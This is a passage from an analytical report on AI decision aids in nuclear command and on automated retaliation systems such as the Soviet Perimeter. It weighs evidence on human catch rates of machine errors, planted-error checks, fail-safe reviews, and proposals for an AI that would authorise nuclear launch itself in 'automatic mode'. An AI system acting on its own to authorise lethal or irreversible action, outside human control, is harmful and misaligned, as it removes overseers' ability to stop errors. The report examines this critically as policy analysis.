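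Other differences favour real crews, who are specialists, usually have more than ten seconds, and can consult other sensors. Nobody has published how often such crews catch the machine's errors, so it's impossible to say which differences matter more.

The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, since participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. In missile warning, operators would make this error if a classifier wrongly removed a real launch from the screen.

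Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, that the problem grows as AI filters and ranks more of the information. The person keeps the authority to decide, they say, but gradually becomes a supervisor who chooses among options the system has already narrowed. They call the effects on human thinking "measurable" but give no measurements. The argument is plausible, and it points to a weakness in the aircraft experiments, where participants always saw the picture and gave their own answer before they received the advice. An officer who sees the machine's conclusion first has no earlier judgement to compare with it.

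### Accidents with people in the loop

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents in 2003, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn, who cite a 2004 Ministry of Defence report among their sources, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friend from foe. An automated decision aid made an error, and the established practice was to default to the automated settings. A unit that follows this practice will catch few errors, however alert its members are.

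The cadets in the West Point experiment were free to ignore the AI and were under no order or rule to trust it. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures require more reliance on an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, bad results can follow even when no individual shows automation bias. The Soviet officer who doubted the 1983 alarm had to go against rules of this kind.

People have also overruled machines that were right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. A rule telling crews to distrust their computers, which might have saved the aircraft in 2003, would not have saved the airliner.

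A more recent case, the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, is hard to use as evidence. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), a commentary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, presents it as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. The US military was using AI to identify possible targets in that war, but this does not establish that AI selected the school, or that an officer saw a wrong recommendation and failed to question it.

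### Showing how far to trust the machine

One proposed remedy is to tell operators how reliable the system is. Both aircraft experiments tested a simple version of this by describing the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they believed the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when they did not. Among the comparable members of the public, the two rates were nearly the same (11.7% and 11.4%).

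Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets calibrate their trust well. But the researchers assigned the labels at random, so "well tested" advice was wrong as often as the rest. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the "well tested" label made them more likely to follow advice even when it was wrong. The experiment shows that labels can change behaviour, but not that they help people catch errors. It also did not test a separate confidence score for each output, which the Pentagon wants from its new threat-analysis software.

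Explanations of the machine's reasoning could also help, but Kahn and colleagues cite research in which both oversimplified and very demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely. The most effective designs in that research made people critically examine the output and verify it independently.

### Planted errors

Supervisors could insert known errors into the machine's output and see whether operators notice. This would give crews practice finding errors and might keep them from assuming the machine is always right. The finding that people are more careful with automation whose accuracy varies gives the idea some indirect support.

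It would also measure c, which is unknown despite promises to keep a human in the loop. If crews catch around 90% of planted errors, about 140 of them are enough to estimate c to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, provided that the errors are independent and resemble real ones. A unit that planted three a week would reach that number in under a year.

Planting errors in a live nuclear warning system would be reckless, because test data in NORAD's working computers caused the 1979 false alarm. A separate training system avoids that danger, but crews would know they were in an exercise and would probably look harder than usual, which would inflate the measured catch rate. No published trial has tested whether nuclear warning crews catch planted errors.

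### A second channel and the time to use it

A second officer looking at the same screen adds little, because the same false picture can mislead both officers. An independent channel gives the second officer different data, such as the direct sensor feeds that Strategic Air Command's staff compared with NORAD's warnings after 1980.

Even an independent channel involves a trade-off. Suppose the machine errs in 1% of cases, and two officers, who err independently, each catch 90% of its errors and wrongly overrule 0.1% of its correct outputs. If either can overrule the machine, adding the second officer cuts uncaught errors from 0.1% to 0.01% of cases. But it also doubles wrong overrulings to about 0.2%, so total error barely changes, from about 0.2% to 0.21%. The second officer is worth having if uncaught errors are much more dangerous than wrong overrulings, as when a false attack warning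 could start a war but radar would soon confirm a real attack that the officers had doubted.

Giving operators separate data is the remedy with the best record in nuclear command, because such data helped officers dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But these were real incidents rather than controlled tests, and they don't establish how often operators catch the machine's errors.

Checking the software's assessment would use some of the minutes that AI is supposed to save. In the illustrative 30-minute missile flight, software gave the president 15 minutes to decide instead of 9. If officers spent three of the six extra minutes comparing the assessment with other data, the president would have 12.

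Horowitz and Kahn found that participants were a little more likely to change their answers in harder rounds. But those rounds both gave participants less time and hid more features, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. When a distinguishing feature was completely hidden, relying on the advice may also have been reasonable. Still, the 1995 alert over the Norwegian rocket suggests a strong practical case for giving people time to check.

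### Fail-safe reviews

Unlike the other remedies, which concern the operators, a fail-safe review examines the whole system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, defines such reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The organisation campaigns for all nuclear-armed states to conduct them.

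It argues that human control is not enough, since it is unclear what control means when leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have too little time to do without them. It adds that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Reviewers could, for example, trace every output that reaches the president back to its sources and ask who could notice an error at each step and what other evidence that person would have. They might find that two supposedly separate channels use the same program.

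The improvements that NORAD made after investigating the 1980 alarms offer some support for periodic reviews. But NORAD already knew from those alarms that something was wrong, whereas a periodic review has to find faults before they cause an alarm. No public study has compared nuclear systems with and without such reviews.

The Senate committee's 2026 draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in autonomous and AI-enabled military systems. If the repository included errors that operators caught as well as those they missed, it could eventually show how often operators catch errors in practice. The draft would also require the Pentagon's testing office to check that these systems work in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms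 Control Association.

### Ranking the claims about human checks

The promises come from the governments and commands that own the weapons, and none of them includes a measured catch rate.

| Claimed gain | Step on the evidence scale |
|---|---|
| Officers with separate data catch false warnings | In service in NC3; four catches in four major alarms, too few to give a reliable rate |
| Military education makes people less likely to follow wrong AI advice | Shown in a comparable task, by one experiment with cadets that could not isolate the effect of education |
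| Confidence labels help operators catch errors | Argued only; labels changed cadets' behaviour, but nobody showed that they improved accuracy |
| Planted errors keep nuclear crews alert | Argued only |
| More time lets operators catch more of an AI system's errors | Argued only |
| Fail-safe reviews find weak human checks before an accident | Argued only |
| A human in the loop reliably stops AI errors in NC3 | Argued only |

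## Automating retaliation after a first strike

A first strike might kill a country's leaders, or cut them off, before they could order a response, even if many of its missiles survived. A promise to keep a human in the loop can therefore be kept only if that human survives and can still communicate. Advocates of automated retaliation argue that the most resilient system is one that can respond even after an attack has destroyed the top of the chain of command. An enemy who expects such a response also has less reason to attack. The Soviet Union built the only known system of this kind, Perimeter, often called Dead Hand.

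### How Perimeter works

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) draws on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), a collection of interviews for the Pentagon, includes an account by General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) describes the duty officer's role. Combined, these accounts give five steps.

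1. Activation. In a crisis, the general staff sends a message to a special radio station. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, so the station can then act without further orders.
2. Blast sensors. Instruments look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radioactivity and a sudden rise in air pressure.
3. Loss of contact. Other devices check the link to the leadership. If the link is dead, the system treats the leaders as dead too.
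4. Duty crew. Authority to launch passes to a junior officer or small crew in a protected bunker.
5. Command rockets. The station sends the launch order through a buried antenna to rockets up to 1,000 kilometres away, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They take off and broadcast the order for about 30 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. The missiles there can launch without any action by their local crews.

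On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, the launches were an exercise of the system. The general staff activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent an order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

The exercise is good evidence that a command rocket could pass on an order, at least to one missile in peacetime. It provides much less evidence about the earlier steps, because there were no nuclear explosions for the sensors to detect and the leaders were alive.

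### How automatic it was

The accounts disagree about whether the sensors can trigger the rockets automatically. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer whom Hines and colleagues interviewed in 1993, said that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, rejected it on General Korobushin's advice. Nine months before Surikov's interview, Korobushin had told the interviewers that the trigger existed.

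| Account | What the sensors do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Set off the command rockets | Switch the system on in a crisis; after that, nobody needs to push a button |
| Surikov, 1993 | Nothing, because the trigger "was never realized" | Not described |
| Blair, 1993 | Help to set off the launch order | The general staff switches the system on; a small team carries out mechanical procedures |
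| Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026 | Help decide whether authority passes to the bunker | An officer in the bunker holds the authority to launch |

One plausible explanation is that engineers proposed a fully automatic system and the military adopted a version with a crew. West Hawaii Today (2012), in an article about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, calls the system "partially automatic" and says it went on combat duty in 1985. It was partially automatic because people had to switch it on beforehand and, in most accounts, a crew had to take the final step.

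These two human steps protect against different errors. If the system is kept off in peacetime, a false signal then has no effect. When the interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system, he replied that it was not on. During a crisis, only the crew could stop a mistake. It might do so if it had authority to refuse and another way to find out what had happened, but it would add little protection if its job was only to carry out Blair's "mechanical procedures". A 2009 article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the final human step as a single man with a launch button in a hidden bunker, who would have few ways to check what his instruments showed.

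Russian officers say Perimeter still works. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, the commander of the missile forces said in 2011 that it was on combat duty, and a former commander said in 2018 that it had "even been improved". Neither statement is independent evidence that the system works, since Russia benefits if its enemies believe it does.

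### The proposal for an American system

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that new weapons may leave a president too little time to respond. They cite an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles, they add, might approach undetected and destroy parts of the command system before anyone could use it. They consider three options: building forces better able to survive a first strike, attacking first on intelligence warning, and threatening the adversary with equally fast weapons. A fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces.

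Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would assess the incoming attack itself. They also concede that AI is "no panacea" and that a program can't learn nuclear war by repeated play, the way one learned the board game Go.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) sets out a later, more detailed version of the proposal. Soon after an election, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data and remind the president of the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic mode and tell the adversary so. The system would then detect incoming weapons, match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. Several algorithms of different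 designs would have to agree at each step, and any disagreement would be referred to a person.

The planning sessions could be an improvement because, as Lowther and McGiffin point out, presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and might go through the process for the first time during a real attack. But the sessions do not require an automatic mode, and even the reminder requires only the manual mode.

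Automatic mode has two weaknesses that Perimeter, as Blair describes it, does not share. It would respond to incoming weapons, whereas Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, so a false warning could start a war if all the algorithms accepted it, for example because they share corrupted data. The rule for disagreements also depends on a qualified person being available, although the system is meant to work when leaders are dead or have no time. In a 2024 article in War on the Rocks, Depp and Scharre argue that such systems often lack the understanding of context that helped Petrov recognise the false alarm of 1983.

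### What already protects retaliation

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argues that the new weapons don't change much. He says Russia's Avangard glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, which gives leaders more time, although they would not know where it would land. This argument is only partly convincing, because ground radars detect the glider late. He adds that Russia's nuclear torpedo could threaten ports but not Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska, and that submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War.

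O'Brien argues more convincingly that retaliation does not depend on one person in Washington. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, where an attacker is unlikely to find them. Mobile command posts can direct the forces, and he suggests equipping the president's aircraft to refuel in flight so that it can stay up longer. He also suggests that American submarines carry letters of last resort, as British ones do.

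If the president dies, American law provides a line of successors beginning with the vice president, but survivors would have to establish who was next and reach that person. Commanders may also have their own authority to launch. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated such authority for various circumstances. Blair describes conditions close to Perimeter's, including loss of contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He presumed in 1993 that the arrangements were still in force.

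How much an automated system adds depends on how many other ways there are to order retaliation. Suppose a leader or legal successor survives and can give the order with probability 0.7, an airborne commander with delegated authority can give it with probability 0.8, letters on submarines work with probability 0.9, and an automated system works with probability 0.9. Suppose also that these succeed or fail independently.

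| Existing ways to order retaliation | Chance without automation | Chance with automation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders and successors | 70% | 97% | 27 |
| Those and an airborne commander | 94% | 99.4% | 5.4 |
| All of those and letters on submarines | 99.4% | 99.94% | 0.54 |

Automating retaliation would help a country a lot if it has few alternatives, but very little if it has several. This may help explain why ChinaTalk, introducing a discussion of nuclear AI, says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Surikov said that well-informed Soviet leaders did not believe their communications, launch systems and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively.

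Delegating launch authority to an officer is also dangerous because the officer might misread the situation or act without justification, and Blair wanted the president to withdraw any such authority. But an officer can at least ask for more information or wait. Lowther and McGiffin object to relying on forces that survive a first strike mainly because many Americans would already be dead. Automated retaliation wouldn't prevent those deaths either, unless it deterred the attack or launched before the weapons arrived.

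### Experiments on automated threats

The best evidence that automation might influence an enemy comes from three survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, who preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. In a scenario set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft.

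In one version, people carry out the threat, while in the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if warning systems detect NATO's attack. In both, British and American intelligence has confirmed Putin's order. Participants then estimated the chance of Russian nuclear use and said whether they would support crossing Putin's red line.

| | First public sample | Second public sample | Members of Parliament |
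|---|---|---|---|
| Size and date | 800, September 2023 | About 1,060, February 2024 | 117, October 2024 |
| Threats each person saw | One of the two | One of the two | Both, in random order |
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use | 12.3 points higher with automation | Significantly higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the red line | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
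| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

Only the first sample was told that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the other two samples because a real system might let a person override the computer. The effect on support for crossing the red line was no longer statistically significant in the second public sample.

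The MPs' answers are harder to interpret. They were less willing to cross the red line when the threat was automated, although they didn't think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for an automated threat, or found backing down easier to justify to voters, but the experiment tested neither explanation. The nine-point difference also represents only ten or eleven people in a sample of 117.

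Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence for automation "somewhat inconsistent" in both their 2025 manuscript and the paper published in January 2026. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, their August 2026 article, is firmer, stating that automation made Russia's threats "more credible and effective". Later in the article, they acknowledge that MPs did not find automated threats more believable, and they call the changes "meaningful but modest". They also put the public's increase in expected nuclear use at over 13 points, perhaps from the second sample, whereas the published paper reports 12.3 points for the first. The published results support the more cautious wording.

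The manuscript also includes a vaguer threat that does not mention nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 34.3% after this threat, 38.5% after the explicit threat under human control and 39.1% after the automated one. Nearly all of the increase came from making the threat explicit.

These experiments measure how people perceive a threat, so they provide no evidence that an automated system would detect an attack correctly, survive it or launch only when it should. Participants also had confirmation that the system was on, which a real government would struggle to get. The scenario concerns a threat meant to protect an invasion, so it does not test whether automated retaliation would deter an attack on a country's leaders.

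### When false launches cancel the gain

Suppose a country faces a yearly chance p of nuclear attack, and automated retaliation would deter a share r of those attacks. The system also has a yearly chance f of launching by mistake. If a false launch is as bad as an attack, the system reduces the overall danger only if

f < p × r

If the yearly chance of attack is 0.1% and the system halves it, the limit on the system's false-launch rate is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 a year. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below this limit would take about 6,000 system-years without a false launch. If the system deters fewer attacks, the limit is lower and more system-years are needed.

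| Share of attacks deterred | Highest acceptable false-launch rate | Failure-free system-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 a year | 6,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 a year | 30,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 a year | 300,000 |

The lower rows are probably more realistic for the United States. A slight increase is unlikely to change the plans of an enemy that already expects a 94% or 99% chance of retaliation.

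Perimeter has existed for about 41 years. Even if it had been switched on the whole time without a false launch, that record would show only that its false-launch rate is below about 7% a year, which is nearly 150 times the limit in the first row. If Russia switches it on only in crises, most of those years provide no evidence about that rate. Blair considers the risk of an accidental launch "impossible to know" but thinks it clearly rises in a crisis.

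Limiting automation to crises reduces the risk. A system that is on 1% of the time can have a false-launch rate of 1 in 20 per year of active operation and still stay within 1 in 2,000 per calendar year. Demonstrating the 1-in-20 rate would take 60 years of active operation, or 6,000 calendar years for one system. Engineers could run ten copies continuously for six years without connecting them to missiles, but the copies would share any design faults, and testing them in quiet conditions would provide little evidence of how they behave in a crisis.

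Requiring both an explosion and a loss of contact guards well against independent faults. If the sensors mistake an earthquake for a nuclear explosion once in 100 years, and contact with the leadership fails for one hour a year, the chance that the two coincide is 0.01 × 1/8,760, or about 1 in 900,000 a year. However, one real explosion near the capital, from a terrorist bomb, an accident or a limited strike, could both set off the sensors and destroy the links to the leadership. Korobushin said that Soviet planners always intended to answer any nuclear use with full force, so an automated system following that plan would turn a small attack into an all-out war.

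### Whether assured retaliation lets leaders wait

Supporters can reply that this calculation leaves out an important benefit, because leaders who know retaliation is assured don't have to act on an uncertain warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) distinguishes four cases by whether the attack is real and whether the president orders an immediate response. The table gives the likely result of each.

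| | President responds at once | President waits |
|---|---|---|
| The attack is real | Missiles leave before the attack can destroy them | Retaliation depends on surviving forces and on a way to order it |
| The alarm is false | The country starts a nuclear war by mistake | No war |

Automated retaliation makes waiting less dangerous when the attack is real, so leaders have less reason to risk war over a false alarm. Suppose a serious false alarm reaches them once in 50 years, and the chance that they mistakenly launch in response is 5%. The yearly risk is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. If assured retaliation cuts that chance from 5% to 1%, the yearly risk falls to 0.02%. Adding this reduction of 0.08 percentage points to the 0.05 from deterrence raises the acceptable false-launch rate to 0.13% a year, about 1 in 770. Showing a rate that low would still take about 2,300 system-years.

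A system like Perimeter can reassure the leaders who own it even if the enemy doesn't know it exists. Blair calls Perimeter secret, and a secret system cannot deter anyone. Lowther and McGiffin mention both reassurance and deterrence in their 2024 article and note that people disagree about why the Soviet Union built Perimeter.

Leaders can wait only if they trust the system, enough missiles survive to make the retaliation serious, and the system itself waits for explosions, as Perimeter does. Perimeter protects the launch order but not the missiles that receive it. According to Korobushin, the command rockets' silos could withstand blast pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with just over 100 for ordinary Soviet missile silos. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would remove the chance to wait, because it responds to weapons still in flight.

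Leaders must also give up their plans to launch early, and there is little sign that Soviet leaders did. Korobushin said the missile forces based all their calculations on launching after they detected an attack but before it landed. Radar confirmed an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, so leaders had more than 10 minutes to decide. Surikov contradicted him, saying the basic Soviet plan was to strike first. Neither described a plan to absorb an attack and let Perimeter respond. Both were partly describing the years before Perimeter entered service, so later plans may have differed.

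Submarines, surviving commanders and delegated authority can also let leaders wait, without adding a machine that might launch by mistake. The case for automation is therefore strongest for a country that has few of these alternatives and cannot quickly develop more. But such a country would also struggle to test the system thoroughly or give it several independent sources of data.

### Ranking the claims for automated retaliation

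Most of the evidence on Perimeter comes from retired Soviet officers and designers, who contradict one another, and from Russian commanders who want the system to frighten their enemies.

| Claimed gain | Step on the evidence scale |
|---|---|
| Command rockets deliver launch orders when other links fail | In service in Soviet and later Russian NC3; a 1984 exercise relayed an order to one missile |
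| A semi-automatic system can retaliate after leaders are dead | In service in NC3, according to Russian officers; no public test of the whole sequence |
| Sensors can trigger retaliation correctly without a human decision | Argued only; Soviet insiders disagree about whether the trigger existed |
| An American automated system would make retaliation more certain | Argued only; other arrangements already provide much of the protection |
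| Automated threats make opponents more likely to back down | Argued only for real systems; survey experiments found modest and inconsistent effects on opinion |
| Assured automated retaliation lets leaders wait out a warning | Argued only |
| Automated retaliation prevents more nuclear wars than it causes | Argued only |
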